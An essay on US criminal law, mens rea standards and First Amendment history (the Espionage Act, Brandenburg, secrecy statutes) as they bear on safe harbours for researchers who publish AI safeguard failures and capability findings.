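# Safe harbours for security research under criminal bans on sharing dangerous AI information

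## What such a ban would cover and how the law tests a speaker's state of mind

A safe harbour is a rule that sets out in advance which conduct will not be punished. Legislatures can write one into a statute, prosecutors can publish one as policy, and companies can offer one to outsiders who test their products. Security researchers care about safe harbours because their work looks a lot like an attack, since they break into systems to find flaws and then tell other people how they did it.

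People who test AI systems learn which requests get past a system's safeguards and how much the system helps with hacking or dangerous biology. Developers and regulators need this knowledge to fix the faults, but someone planning a crime could use it to exploit them. Dual-use capability information is information about what an AI system can do, or how its safeguards fail, that can be used for both protection and harm. A legislature alarmed by the harm might make sharing it a crime. Whether such a law could spare people who do protective work depends largely on what the prosecution would have to prove about the speaker's state of mind.

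### Hazardous information, and the law in October 2026

The usual term for the underlying danger, "information hazard", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines it as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Bostrom distinguishes several ways the risk can spread, and three of them bear on AI. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. For example, the idea that fission could drive a bomb might be enough for a well-prepared developer to work out the rest. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent possibility that was already public, which saves an adversary from having to search for it.

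A ban that covered only data would not affect most AI safety research, but one that extended to ideas and attention would cover much of it, since a paper warning that models can help with some crime also draws criminals' attention to them. Bostrom did not argue for any ban. He set aside how common the harms are and how they compare with the benefits of open information. He also noted that clumsy suppression can backfire, as when Margaret Thatcher tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright, and it became a bestseller.

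As of early October 2026, no country appears to have a general criminal ban on sharing dual-use capability information. Older, narrower laws cover parts of it, including secrecy statutes, hacking-tool offences and export controls. The most direct evidence on new AI laws comes from the United States. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), by disclose.io, a group that campaigns for legal protection of security researchers, reviewed ten measures in seven states as they stood on 24 August, when four were already law. All ten put duties on large AI developers, and none creates an offence for researchers or a safe harbour for them.

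Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), the penalties apply to violating or circumventing the bill's limits on developing and deploying AI, not to publishing information about it. The bill is unlikely to pass, as the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported. Mark and Scher's *Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines a proposal closer to a ban on sharing, under which federal agencies could classify AI research even when private researchers had done it. They expect courts to treat this as a classic prior restraint (an order that stops publication in advance), which American law presumes unconstitutional.

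### Three people a ban might reach

Suppose a legislature passed a general ban anyway. A red-teamer, someone who attacks a system or tries to make it misbehave to find its weaknesses, discovers that phrasing requests in a certain style gets a commercial chatbot to answer ones it would normally refuse, and she publishes an account of the failure. A safety researcher tests how much a model can help with laboratory work that might contribute to a biological weapon, and he publishes the results. A journalist publishes an internal test report leaked from an AI company because the public did not know what the company's tests had found.

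Nobody in this group wants anyone hurt, but each would concede on reflection that some reader might have bad intentions. The red-teamer and the researcher understand what they are releasing better than almost anyone. The journalist may understand it less well, and she had no part in producing it.

### A ladder of standards

Criminal liability normally requires both a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, according to *Artificial Guilt*, Just Security's guide for lawyers on AI and criminal law. American courts long sorted states of mind into "general intent" and "specific intent", terms that *Default Culpability Requirements* (2020), a law review article, describes as vague and confusing. The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, instead defines four terms: purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. The Code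 is not law, but *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022) says its treatment of these terms has influenced American criminal law more than any other part of the Code. Laws about speech have also relied on looser standards, and a few offences require no culpable state of mind.

An everyday case shows how far apart the standards are. A locksmith discovers that a popular bicycle lock opens in seconds with a household object and posts a video demonstrating it. Of the fifty thousand people who watch, most own the lock or are merely curious, and a few steal bicycles. A hypothetical statute prohibits publishing information that helps people steal.

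Under the Code, a person acts **purposely** as to a result when causing it is his "conscious object". By this standard, the locksmith is guilty only if he wanted thieves to steal bicycles. A rough test is whether he would consider the video a failure if no thief used it.

The locksmith acts with **knowledge** if he is aware that the result is practically certain, whether or not he wants it. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Second Draft of Report No. 2* gives the example of a children's rights advocate who blows up a factory that relies on child labour, practically certain that the night guard will die but wishing he wouldn't. The locksmith has this knowledge if the police tell him that thieves keep learning from his video and he leaves it up. He also has it if a friend says "I want to take the blue one outside the station" and he explains the trick, because he knows what the friend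 intends and doesn't have to predict what a crowd will do.

A person acts **recklessly** when he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and doing so is a gross departure from what a law-abiding person would do in his position. The locksmith thought about thieves and posted anyway. Whether that was reckless depends on his reasons and circumstances, because the nature and purpose of the conduct matter under the Code's definition. If the manufacturer had ignored his letters for six months while owners went on trusting the lock, he has a decent argument that he was not reckless.

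**Reason to believe.** Suppose he never thought about thieves. He still meets this standard, because he knew how the lock worked and how many people followed his channel, and a reasonable person who knew those facts would have expected thefts. A bare "reason to believe" standard resembles negligence under the Code, but negligence also requires an unjustifiable risk and a gross departure from reasonable care.

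Under the **bad tendency** test, which American courts used against wartime dissent, speech can be punished if its natural and probable effect is harmful. A locksmith's video on opening locks, for example, tends to help thieves. The court either ignores the locksmith's actual state of mind or infers it from that tendency, and no theft need be imminent.

If an offence has **no mental element**, the locksmith is guilty even if he meant to upload a film about his holiday and picked the wrong file. The Code mostly limits this liability to minor violations and to offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly intended it.

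Proof of purpose satisfies a knowledge requirement, and proof of either satisfies recklessness. However, the definition of recklessness leaves room to argue that the risk was worth running, while the definition of knowledge does not. A locksmith with twelve viewers, who sees only a risk that one of them is a thief, can therefore defend himself by pointing to the public benefit. If he has fifty thousand viewers and is practically certain that one is a thief, he cannot answer the charge that way and needs a separate defence of justification. This is a concern for anyone who publishes to the world, because a large audience can turn a risk into a near-certainty.

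The wording of a ban matters as much as the mental state it requires. "Knowingly publishes information that assists theft" might mean that the locksmith must know the information assists theft, or only that he must know he is publishing it. The Code's default rule favours the first reading, because it applies a stated mental requirement to every material element of the offence unless a contrary purpose plainly appears. Even then, he need not know that publishing the information is illegal. The meaning of "wilfully" is less settled. Under the Code, acting knowingly is normally enough, but Just Security notes that in some regulatory fields, including export controls, prosecutors may have to prove that the accused knew his act was unlawful.

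### Motive is a different question

Showing that a researcher "meant well" does not settle whether she had criminal intent, because intent concerns what a person is trying to bring about and motive concerns why. Suppose a locksmith posts a video showing how to defeat a lock, hoping for a wave of thefts that will make the manufacturer recall it. He is guilty even under a purpose standard, because he wants the thefts to happen, however admirable his motive. A locksmith who posts the same video for the advertising money, and would rather nobody stole anything, is innocent under that standard, though his motive is fairly shabby.

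The American law of treason depends on this distinction. In *Haupt v. United States* (1947), a father had sheltered his son, a Nazi saboteur. *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (Volokh, 2005) explains that this was treason if the father helped his son partly because he wanted the enemy to win, but not if he acted only out of love, even if he knew that his help would benefit the enemy. The jury could use Haupt's earlier remarks about Germany to decide why he had helped. Justice Holmes, dissenting in *Abrams v. United States* (1919), had similarly written that, in the strict sense, a person does not intend a consequence "unless that consequence is the aim of the deed", though he allowed that a deeper motive might lie behind the aim.

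A legislature that wants motive to matter must say so, for example by protecting people who act "in good faith" or "in the public interest". A purpose requirement alone does not make motive relevant.

### The same words reach lawful and criminal readers

Volokh, then a law professor at UCLA, defined crime-facilitating speech as any communication that, intentionally or not, conveys information that makes it easier or safer for some listeners to commit crimes, torts, acts of war or suicide, or to get away with them. This covers much more than AI test results, including bomb manuals, chemistry textbooks, newspaper stories that name a website full of pirated films, academic articles on computer security flaws, and a driver flashing his headlights to warn of a speed trap. None of these is incitement, because they provide means to people who may already want to commit a crime rather than persuading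 anyone to want to.

Most of this material is dual-use, and the publisher usually can't separate lawful readers from criminal ones. Volokh compares this to selling alcohol. A shopkeeper who sells beer to a boy he knows to be under age breaks the law, but a brewer who supplies distributors in a college town does not, even though he can be sure that some of the beer will reach minors. Rules that make sense for helping a known individual are a poor fit for publication, because a publisher who helps a criminal also helps everybody else.

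He argues against a knowledge standard because a thoughtful journalist who writes about a pirate website has to know that, among many thousands of readers, somebody will probably use it. If she doesn't know, the copyright owner can inform her by letter. Under a knowledge standard, most of the publishers on his list would therefore be convicted, and under a recklessness standard, more might be. He takes seriously the reply that the harms can be grave and that people could still argue about policy without the technical details. But he thinks this underrates the details, because someone who claims that a security measure doesn't work, and adds that she may not explain why, will convince few people. He concedes that restrictions would most affect scientific and technical writing, which depends on detail.

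A purpose standard seems the obvious remedy, and the Justice Department once relied on one in a case close to the red-teamer's. In *United States v. McDanel*, a prosecution for revealing a security flaw, the government asked an appeals court in 2003 to reverse the conviction. It argued that such a disclosure could violate federal hacking law only if the speaker intended to facilitate security violations, rather than to press the software's producer to fix the flaw, and conceded that the trial had not shown that intent. The standard did save the defendant, but only after he had been tried and convicted.

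Volokh has more basic doubts about a purpose test than the delay. Someone who publishes dangerous information may want crimes to happen, or may want to inform lawful readers, make money, resist censorship, or help a friend even though he would prefer that the friend drop the plan. Strictly speaking, only the first of these aims counts as the required purpose. Even the publisher of a notorious manual on contract killing probably just wanted sales. The standard would therefore let off some people whom most voters would want punished. And because the same text is consistent with several of these aims, a jury often has to guess which one the speaker had.

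Jurors tend to assume good intentions in people they agree with. When they look for firmer evidence of intent, the best available is often what the speaker has said before. Volokh imagines a biochemist who writes about how illegal drugs are made and also argues that drugs should be legal. A jury that knows about both may see the technical article as an attempt to help drug-makers, so a prudent biochemist would give up either the technical writing or the advocacy. Appeal courts are unlikely to correct the jury, since they seldom revisit its view of whether a witness was lying. Similarly, a safety researcher who had publicly called for AI companies to close would have reason to worry about publishing a failure in one of those companies' safeguards.

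Just Security describes cases in which conduct supplied the evidence of purpose. Managers of Backpage, a classified advertising website, were charged with facilitating prostitution, and the government proved its case with evidence that staff had rewritten advertisements to disguise what was on sale and coached advertisers on getting past moderation. FedEx allegedly kept shipping for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it gave them the same service as its other customers, and the Justice Department dropped the case four days into the trial without explaining why. Tailored help suggests purpose more strongly than a service offered to everyone on the same terms. A researcher's conduct around a disclosure can also be evidence, including whether she warned the company first, what detail she held back and where she posted it. For careful researchers, this makes Volokh's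 problem of guessing at a speaker's purpose smaller than he suggests. It helps less with an anonymous hobbyist who posts a finding with a joke attached.

Volokh's own proposal almost entirely drops the speaker's purpose as a test. He would protect crime-facilitating speech unless the speaker addresses one person or a small group he knows is likely to use it to commit a crime, the information has almost no lawful value, or it could cause extraordinary harm on the scale of a nuclear attack or a plague. By extraordinary harm he meant tens of thousands of deaths in a single incident, and he would not ask courts to estimate how likely the attack was. He was tentative about this last exception and admitted that secrecy might hamper defenders more than attackers. The exception is awkward for AI because biological capability is one of the subjects on which outside testing matters most.

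### Where the protection can sit

So far, the speaker's protection has come from what the prosecution must prove to establish the offence. Legislatures can also put that protection elsewhere, and the same wording about good faith can have very different consequences for a researcher depending on where it appears.

| Form of protection | Who carries the burden | When it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Element of the offence | The prosecution, beyond reasonable doubt | From the charging decision onwards, though disputes about state of mind tend to go to trial |
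| Defence | The accused must raise it and, under some laws, prove it | Mainly at trial, once the prosecution has made out the offence |
| Exemption | Depends on the drafting; the accused may have to show that it applies | Before anyone acts, if the text is clear enough to check conduct against |
| Promise not to prosecute or sue | Nobody has to prove it in court, because it is usually not a rule of criminal liability | Before a charge or lawsuit, for as long as whoever made the promise keeps it |

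In the locksmith's case, the words "with the purpose of assisting theft" would be an element of the offence. A defence would allow him to show that he had a reasonable excuse. An exemption might exclude anyone who gave the manufacturer ninety days' notice. The local prosecutor could promise not to prosecute, or the manufacturer could promise not to sue, but the manufacturer's promise would not bind the prosecutor.

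The burden of proof matters most in doubtful cases, and a speaker's state of mind is often in doubt. If a jury can't decide whether the locksmith wanted thefts, it must acquit him when intent is an element the prosecution has to prove, but convict him on the same evidence when lack of intent is a defence he has to prove. Reformed American codes generally write the prosecution's burden into their text. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Report 2 First Draft Recommendations for Chapter 2* repeats the classic reason for this, that people going about their ordinary affairs should be confident that the state cannot convict them without convincing a factfinder of their guilt.

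Exemptions are useful because a researcher can read them before she starts work. An exemption can be written into a definition. disclose.io praises Connecticut's new AI law for defining a "cyberattack" as access without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, so that a test with the owner's permission never counts as one. That law imposes duties on developers and creates no crime for researchers, but the same drafting technique would work in a criminal ban. The weakness of exemptions is their limited scope. The American copyright exemption for security research, for instance, expressly gives no protection under other laws.

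Promises not to prosecute are easier to obtain than other protections, but also easier to lose. The Justice Department's policy on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, says that prosecutors should decline cases of good-faith security research and that nobody may rely on the policy to create an enforceable right. A researcher charged anyway might invoke the *Model Penal Code*, which offers a defence to people who reasonably relied on an official statement of the law that later proved wrong. She would have to prove the defence on the balance of probabilities. It probably wouldn't apply, because a charging policy describes whom prosecutors intend to pursue and doesn't change what the offence means.

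## The 1917 Espionage Act and the bad-tendency test

In June 1917, two months after the United States entered the First World War, the U.S. Congress passed the Espionage Act. Most of it dealt with spying, military secrets and neutrality, but section 3 created three wartime offences that a person could commit just by speaking. Congress made it a crime to "willfully make or convey false reports or false statements with intent to interfere" with the armed forces or to help the enemy, to "willfully cause or attempt to cause insubordination, disloyalty, mutiny, or refusal of duty" in the forces, or to "willfully obstruct" recruiting. The maximum prison sentence was twenty years. As written, all three offences required willful conduct, but prosecutors used them to imprison people for fairly ordinary dissent.

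In *The Emergence of Modern First Amendment Doctrine*, Rabban (1983) reports about two thousand prosecutions under the Act. The government brought the overwhelming majority of them under section 3, and won. One jury convicted a minister for handing out a pamphlet teaching that Christians should not kill in wars. Another convicted twenty-seven South Dakota farmers for petitioning their governor about which counties the draft exempted.

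Some people predicted this while the bill was before Congress. Senator Albert Cummins warned that the law of intent assumes "one means the thing which naturally flows from his act or word". Gilbert Roe, a lawyer for the Free Speech League, told a House committee that in wartime a jury would therefore convict whenever a federal prosecutor asked. The committee's chairman assured a colleague that the insubordination clause would cover only wilfully false statements, but several judges later held that true statements could also violate it.

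Historians disagree about whether Congress wanted this result. Bunk's *How The Espionage Act Became a Tool of Repression* reports Geoffrey Stone's view that the legislators did not intend anything so severe. Rabban concludes from the debates that members who fought hard for the newspapers were mostly content, and often eager, to see radical opponents of the war punished. His evidence on the general mood is strong, though he notes that hardly anyone discussed section 3 itself.

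In May 1918 Congress widened the section with *An Act To amend section three, title one, of the Act* (1918), often called the Sedition Act. The new act made it a crime to wilfully publish "disloyal, profane, scurrilous, or abusive language" about the form of government, the Constitution, the armed forces, the flag or the uniform. The prosecution did not have to prove any further intent for that offence. For another new offence, urging cuts in war production, it had to prove that the speaker intended "to cripple or hinder the United States" in the war. The act also included one small safe harbour, which exempted "bona fide and not disloyal advice to an investor" from a new ban on obstructing the sale of war bonds. It gave reporters and clergymen no comparable protection. Congress repealed the 1918 amendments after the war, but the 1917 offences are still in the federal code.

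### How the intent requirement disappeared

Juries have to infer what someone intended from what he did. In 1917, judges commonly guided them with the rule that a person is presumed to intend the natural and usual consequences of his acts. The rule does little damage when a man fires a gun at someone across a room, because the consequence is close to certain and he probably had no other reason to fire. But speech affects many people in many ways, so a prosecutor can nearly always find a harmful effect and call it natural.

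The locksmith's video tends to help thieves, and the law presumes that he intended its natural consequences, so it presumes he intended thefts. The prosecution can therefore prove purpose, the most demanding standard, using only evidence of bad tendency, one of the least demanding.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the bad-tendency test in *Shaffer v. United States* (1919). Shaffer and his wife had distributed 125 copies of a book that called patriotism murder and the spirit of the devil. He argued that the book contained opinions and no false statements. The court replied that the question was whether the "natural and probable tendency and effect" of the words was to produce what the statute condemned. It reasoned that a book could obstruct recruiting without mentioning it, because an attack on the justice of the war weakens the patriotism that makes men enlist.

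Shaffer also argued that nobody had shown he acted wilfully. The judges cited his hostility to the war and the copies he had hidden at home, and said the law presumed that he intended the "natural and probable consequences" of anything he did knowingly. The court thus treated the book's tendency as proof of both harm and intent. It did not have the trial judge's instructions to the jury and assumed they were proper, so the jury may have applied a stricter test than the appeal judges did.

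Three weeks later, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Schenck v. United States*. Charles Schenck, a Socialist Party official, had helped send leaflets against conscription to men already called up. Justice Holmes, writing for a unanimous Court, said that the senders would not have posted the document unless they intended it "to have some effect". He could not see what effect it might have on such men except to influence them to obstruct the draft. But the leaflet had confined itself, at least in form, to peaceful measures such as petitioning for repeal, so it could also have influenced them to petition.

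*Schenck* is famous for a different passage. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Schenck v. United States* describes the question as whether words create "a clear and present danger" of evils that Congress has a right to prevent. Later judges made this test protective of speech, but it did not help Schenck. Rabban argues that Holmes meant nothing libertarian by it at the time, and that he continued to judge speech by its tendency in the cases decided a week later.

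The U.S. Supreme Court's *Debs v. United States* (1919) is the most troubling of these cases for anyone drafting an intent requirement, because the trial judge gave the jury a good one. Eugene Debs, several times the Socialist candidate for president, had given a speech in Canton, Ohio, in June 1918. He spoke mostly about socialism, but he also praised comrades imprisoned for opposing the draft and told his listeners that they were fit for something better than "slavery and cannon fodder". The judge told the jurors that citizens were free to criticise and disapprove of government policy. They could convict only if the words had a "natural tendency and reasonably probable effect" of obstructing recruiting and Debs also had "the specific intent to do so in his mind".

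The jury convicted Debs anyway, and he received ten years. To show intent, the prosecution used an anti-war programme that he had endorsed about an hour before speaking, along with the court records of the comrades he had praised. Holmes saw nothing wrong with this. In his view, if Debs accepted the programme's call for active opposition to the war, that was evidence that he meant any obstructive words to have that effect. Volokh's biochemist is in much the same position, because his support for legalising drugs makes his chemistry look criminal.

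Appeals rarely helped, because judges treated tendency and intent as questions for the jury. In *Pierce v. United States* (1920), the U.S. Supreme Court again let jurors decide whether a pamphlet tended to produce the forbidden consequences.

### What Hand and Holmes proposed

Learned Hand, a young federal trial judge in New York, had tried to prevent this within weeks of the Act's passage. The city's postmaster refused to mail the August 1917 issue of *The Masses*, a revolutionary magazine, because he thought its attacks on the war tended to cause insubordination and obstruct recruiting. Hand ordered him to accept it (Weinstein 2018, *Learned Hand’s Masses Decision*).

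Hand conceded to the postmaster that stirring up discontent with the war probably promoted a mutinous temper among the troops, but he denied that this mattered. Blasi explains in *Learned Hand's Seven Other Ideas About the Freedom of Speech* that, under Hand's reading of the Act, the government could not punish its critics or bar them from the mails unless they told readers that breaking the law was in their interest or, in Hand's fuller version, was their duty. A judge could apply this test by reading the magazine, without predicting what readers would do or guessing what the editors privately hoped for.

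Hand was interpreting the statute, and he left open whether Congress could have gone further. The appeals court soon reversed him and returned to judging words by their natural and reasonable effect. Government lawyers later raised a fair objection to his approach before the Supreme Court in *Debs*, that a clever speaker can incite a crime in veiled language and escape punishment. Hand himself later cited Mark Antony's funeral speech, which urges violence while claiming to discourage it. His test also has an odd result for technical information. The locksmith would go free even if he had made the video for a gang of thieves, because he never tells anyone to steal.

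Holmes changed his position in November 1919, eight months after *Debs*, in *Abrams v. United States*. The defendants were Russian immigrants who had scattered leaflets in New York calling for a general strike to protest against the sending of American troops to Russia. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld their convictions. It needed adequate evidence on only one count, because no sentence exceeded what a single count allowed. The majority held that people must answer for the likely effects of their acts, and that a strike in the arms factories would have hampered the war against Germany, whatever the strikers felt about Russia.

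Holmes, dissenting, read intent strictly, as the aim of the deed. The defendants' aim was to help Russia, with which the United States was not at war. He imagined a patriot who thinks the country is wasting money on aeroplanes and successfully urges it to make fewer. Even if the cuts hindered the war effort, Holmes argued, nobody would call the patriot a criminal, though the harm followed naturally from what he said.

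In his dissent, Holmes read the Constitution as letting the government punish speech that produced *or* was intended to produce a clear and imminent danger. He added the requirement of imminence, so a distant or speculative harm would no longer be enough. Later readers often credit him with requiring both specific intent and immediate danger, but the strict intent requirement came from the wording of the 1918 statute.

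### From Gitlow to Hess

The Supreme Court took fifty years to adopt anything as protective as either man's test. In *Gitlow v. New York* (1925), it upheld the conviction of a socialist who had published a revolutionary manifesto, although the prosecution offered no evidence that it had affected anyone. The state legislature had already decided that advocating the violent overthrow of government was dangerous, and the majority held that courts need not ask whether a particular publication created a danger. A legislature could likewise declare a whole category of AI information hazardous. If courts followed *Gitlow*, a researcher could not defend herself by showing that her own paper was harmless.

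*Dennis v. United States* (1951) concerned eleven Communist Party leaders, whom a jury had convicted of conspiring to teach and advocate the overthrow of the government. The trial judge had required proof that they meant to bring it about as soon as circumstances allowed. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions, and its leading opinion borrowed a formula from Learned Hand, by then an appeals judge. Courts should ask whether the gravity of the evil, "discounted by its improbability", justifies the restriction on speech. The case for restriction therefore grows with the gravity of the harm multiplied by its probability, so a very small probability is enough when the harm is huge. The government did not have to show that a revolution was near. A government worried about engineered plagues could use the same formula to justify restricting speech, even if such a plague were very unlikely.

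The Court narrowed its reading of the same statute in *Yates v. United States* (1957), which concerned lower-ranking Communist officials in California. It held that the statute covered only advocacy of action, in which the speaker urges listeners to do something, now or later, and not merely to believe something. Teaching violent overthrow as an abstract principle was lawful, even if the teacher had an evil intent. The Court threw out all fourteen convictions. Prosecutors now had to show that the speaker's words called for action, as well as proving bad intent.

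*Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) made a stricter version of this a constitutional rule. Ohio had convicted a Ku Klux Klan leader of advocating violence as a means of political reform after he talked at a filmed rally about possible "revengeance" against the government. The Court held that a state may not forbid advocacy of force or lawbreaking unless it is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and "likely to incite or produce such action". The prosecution therefore has to prove that the speaker aimed at lawless action, that the action was imminent, and that the speech was likely to bring it about.

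Four years later, *Hess v. Indiana* showed how much the law had changed since 1919. As police cleared a street during an anti-war protest, Gregory Hess said loudly that the demonstrators would take the street "later" or "again". The state courts relied on a finding that he intended to incite further disorder and was likely to do so. The Supreme Court examined the evidence for itself and reversed his conviction. Hess had not addressed any particular person or group, and at worst he had advocated illegal action at some indefinite future time. The Court added that a state could not punish his words for having a tendency to lead to violence.

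### Did intent fail, or the way of proving it?

In *Shaffer*, the problem looks like a bad rule of evidence. Without the presumption about natural consequences, the prosecution would have had to show that Shaffer wanted to obstruct recruiting, rather than to spread his religion or sell books. Rabban also found a few judges who enforced the intent requirement. In *United States v. Hall*, the defendant had called President Wilson a tool of Wall Street and said he would flee to avoid the war. Judge Bourquin accepted the presumption, but thought it "absurd" to infer an intent to interfere with the army from remarks made at picnics and in saloon arguments in a Montana village sixty miles from the nearest railway. He directed an acquittal, which so annoyed the Justice Department that it asked Congress to change the Act. Another court reversed a conviction because the trial judge had not asked jurors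 to consider whether the defendant was too drunk to form the required intent.

American law has since fixed part of this problem. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), a murder case, the Supreme Court held that judges may not tell jurors that the law presumes a person intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts, because jurors might think the accused has to disprove his intent. So a new ban with a purpose requirement would protect defendants better on this point than section 3 did.

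*Debs* is much harder to explain in this way. The judge told the jury to find specific intent separately, and it did. *Sandstrom* would not have helped Debs, because jurors may still infer intent from the evidence, and the evidence was his politics. Better instructions do little for a defendant whose jurors feel they must convict. In another case the judge warned jurors to set aside their feelings about the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union, but they convicted its speaker anyway. Judge Amidon, who tried many of these cases, wrote privately that ordinarily competent jurors believed they had to return guilty verdicts to prove their loyalty.

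The jury may have been right about Debs's intent. He told them he abhorred war and admitted obstructing it, and he would hardly have regretted a failure of recruitment. People who sincerely oppose a policy often do want to frustrate it, so even an accurate finding of intent can send a dissenter to prison. A red-teamer, by contrast, normally wants the company to fix the fault, so an honest application of a purpose standard should acquit her. But she would depend on the same kind of trial, with jurors who may be as frightened as Debs's were.

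This history is therefore a stronger argument against relying on intent alone than against having an intent requirement. Better rules of proof would probably have prevented Shaffer's conviction. They would not have been enough for Debs, but under *Brandenburg* a judge could have accepted that he hoped men would refuse to serve and still dismissed the case, because nothing unlawful was about to happen when he finished speaking. Imminence and likelihood are not perfectly objective either, but a court can assess them from the time, place and audience without judging the defendant's character.

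### Why Brandenburg does not settle the matter for technical information

*Brandenburg* may not protect a researcher charged with publishing a safeguard failure, because its rule concerns advocacy and she has not advocated anything. A court could reason that she cannot be convicted, since the state may forbid advocacy only when it meets the three conditions and her paper meets none of them. It could equally decide that her paper is a different kind of speech to which the rule does not apply. The Supreme Court has never said which is right for instructions in general.

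Imminence is the requirement that fits instructions worst. If someone urges a crowd to commit a crime next month, other people have a month to argue against it, and the listeners may cool down. Instructions still work after someone argues against them, and a reader can keep them for years and use them when he is ready, so delay does not make them safer. Applied literally, the imminence requirement would protect a person who explained a lock to a burglar planning a job for next month, though a court would readily convict that person under the ordinary law on aiding crime. Justice Stevens noted the difficulty in 2002, when the Court declined to hear *Stewart v. McCoy*, about a man who had advised members of an Arizona street gang on how to organise. He thought the reasons for requiring imminence in cases of mere advocacy might not apply to speech that performs a teaching function.

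That is an argument for giving instructions less protection than advocacy. The argument for giving them as much or more is that lawful readers often need technical facts but seldom need a call to riot. A speaker banned from giving the riot speech can say nearly all of it another way, whereas a ban on the technical facts deprives the bicycle lock's owner of the warning. *Brandenburg* offers no way to weigh those readers' interests, because few lawful readers have an interest in a speech that is about to start a riot.

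In 1917 Congress treated the publication of defence information differently from political agitation. The original Espionage bill would have let the President prohibit the publication of defence information useful to the enemy, with a proviso protecting discussion, comment and criticism of the government. The newspapers' allies in Congress did not trust the proviso, and the House had the whole provision struck out. Rabban thinks this was partly because a ban on facts would have threatened every major daily, however patriotic, but not a socialist tirade that contained no military details. Congress kept the provisions that could be used against such tirades, and the case law from *Schenck* to *Hess* grew out of prosecutions for that sort of speech.

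## Secret-information laws and the press

The House struck press censorship out of the 1917 Espionage bill, but Congress passed the sections that protected military secrets. It later added three more laws against revealing particular kinds of dangerous information. People can break these laws without urging anyone to act. That makes the laws a closer model for a ban on dual-use capability information than the wartime dissent cases, since a researcher who publishes a safeguard failure is also reporting something true that other people might misuse.

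### What each law requires

Section 793 of the federal criminal code, *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*, derives from secrecy provisions enacted in 1917. A person commits an offence under it if he "willfully communicates" national defence material to someone not entitled to receive it. If the secret is information rather than a document, he must also have "reason to believe" that it "could be used" to harm the United States or to benefit another country. One subsection applies to people who hold the material lawfully, such as officials. In 1950 Congress added another for people who hold it without authority, which, as written, covers a reporter with a leaked file.

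The Atomic Energy Act protects Restricted Data, which covers all data on designing, making or using nuclear weapons, and some on nuclear materials and power, unless the government has declassified it. Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, someone who discloses the data "with intent to injure the United States", or to give another country an advantage, can go to prison for life. Someone who discloses it "with reason to believe such data will be utilized" for either purpose faces at most ten years. As written, "will be utilized" protects a speaker much better than the "could be used" of section 793, because somebody could misuse almost any fact about weapons.

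Insiders get less protection than outsiders. Under the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data*, current and former government employees, contractors and licensees break the law if they "knowingly" pass the data to an unauthorised person, even if they had no reason to expect harm, though the penalty is only a fine. The distinction is sensible because insiders have accepted a duty of secrecy and know roughly what it covers. Section 793 barely makes this distinction, applying almost the same test to an official as to a stranger who finds the official's papers on a train.

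Congress passed section 798 of the U.S. criminal code, *Disclosure of classified information*, in 1950 to protect codes and intercepted communications. It applies to anyone who "knowingly and willfully" reveals classified information about these subjects, and expressly includes anyone who "publishes" it. Prosecutors do not have to show that the accused had reason to expect harm, because Congress had already decided that such disclosures were harmful. In *United States v. Boyce* (1979), a federal appeals court held that the law applies even if officials were wrong to classify the information. One narrow exemption lets people answer a lawful demand from a congressional committee.

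The last of the four, the Intelligence Identities Protection Act of 1982, makes it a crime to reveal the names of undercover agents. For people who never had access to classified information, Congress wrote an unusual test based on their purpose.

| Law | State of mind the prosecution must prove | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act, graver offence | "intent to injure the United States" or to secure an advantage for another country | Life |
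| Atomic Energy Act, lesser offence | "reason to believe" that someone "will" use the data for either end | 10 years |
| Section 793, communicating defence information | "willfully", with "reason to believe" the information "could be used" to injure the United States or help another country | 10 years |
| Section 798, communications intelligence | "knowingly and willfully" | 10 years |
| 1982 Act, people without access to secrets | "a pattern of activities intended to identify and expose covert agents", with "reason to believe" it would impede intelligence work | 3 years |

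### Orders to stop publication

In June 1971 the *New York Times* began printing extracts from the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. Daniel Ellsberg, a military analyst who had worked on the study, had copied it. The government won temporary court orders against the *Times* and then the *Washington Post*. On 30 June the Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers by six votes to three, in *New York Times Co. v. United States*. The Court's unsigned opinion held that the government had not overcome the heavy presumption against any prior restraint. Justice Stewart, whose vote the newspapers probably needed, could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

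The ruling allowed the newspapers to print but did not protect them from prosecution for doing so. Justice White, who also voted for them, wrote that he would have no difficulty upholding criminal convictions on facts too weak to justify an injunction, and he pointed prosecutors to sections 793 and 798. Justice Douglas disagreed about section 793. He noted that Congress, after rejecting censorship of the press in 1917, had used the word "publish" in other parts of the Espionage Act but not in that section. The Court has never settled whether section 793 applies to publishing.

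There are good reasons to scrutinise an injunction more strictly than a prosecution. A judge who grants an injunction has to predict the harm from an unpublished text, often within days and on secret evidence. If the editor prints it despite the injunction, she can be in contempt of court whatever her intentions and even if no harm follows. At a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove her state of mind to a jury beyond reasonable doubt, and by then readers have the article. But the difference is smaller for the writer than for the public, because the threat of ten years in prison can deter publication even without an injunction.

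In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government won an injunction against publication of an article explaining in general terms how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had written it for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin. He wanted to show that nuclear secrecy kept the public out of policy debate and did little to stop other countries from building bombs. Morland had no security clearance and drew on published sources, interviews with people who worked in the field, and tours of weapons plants made with official permission.

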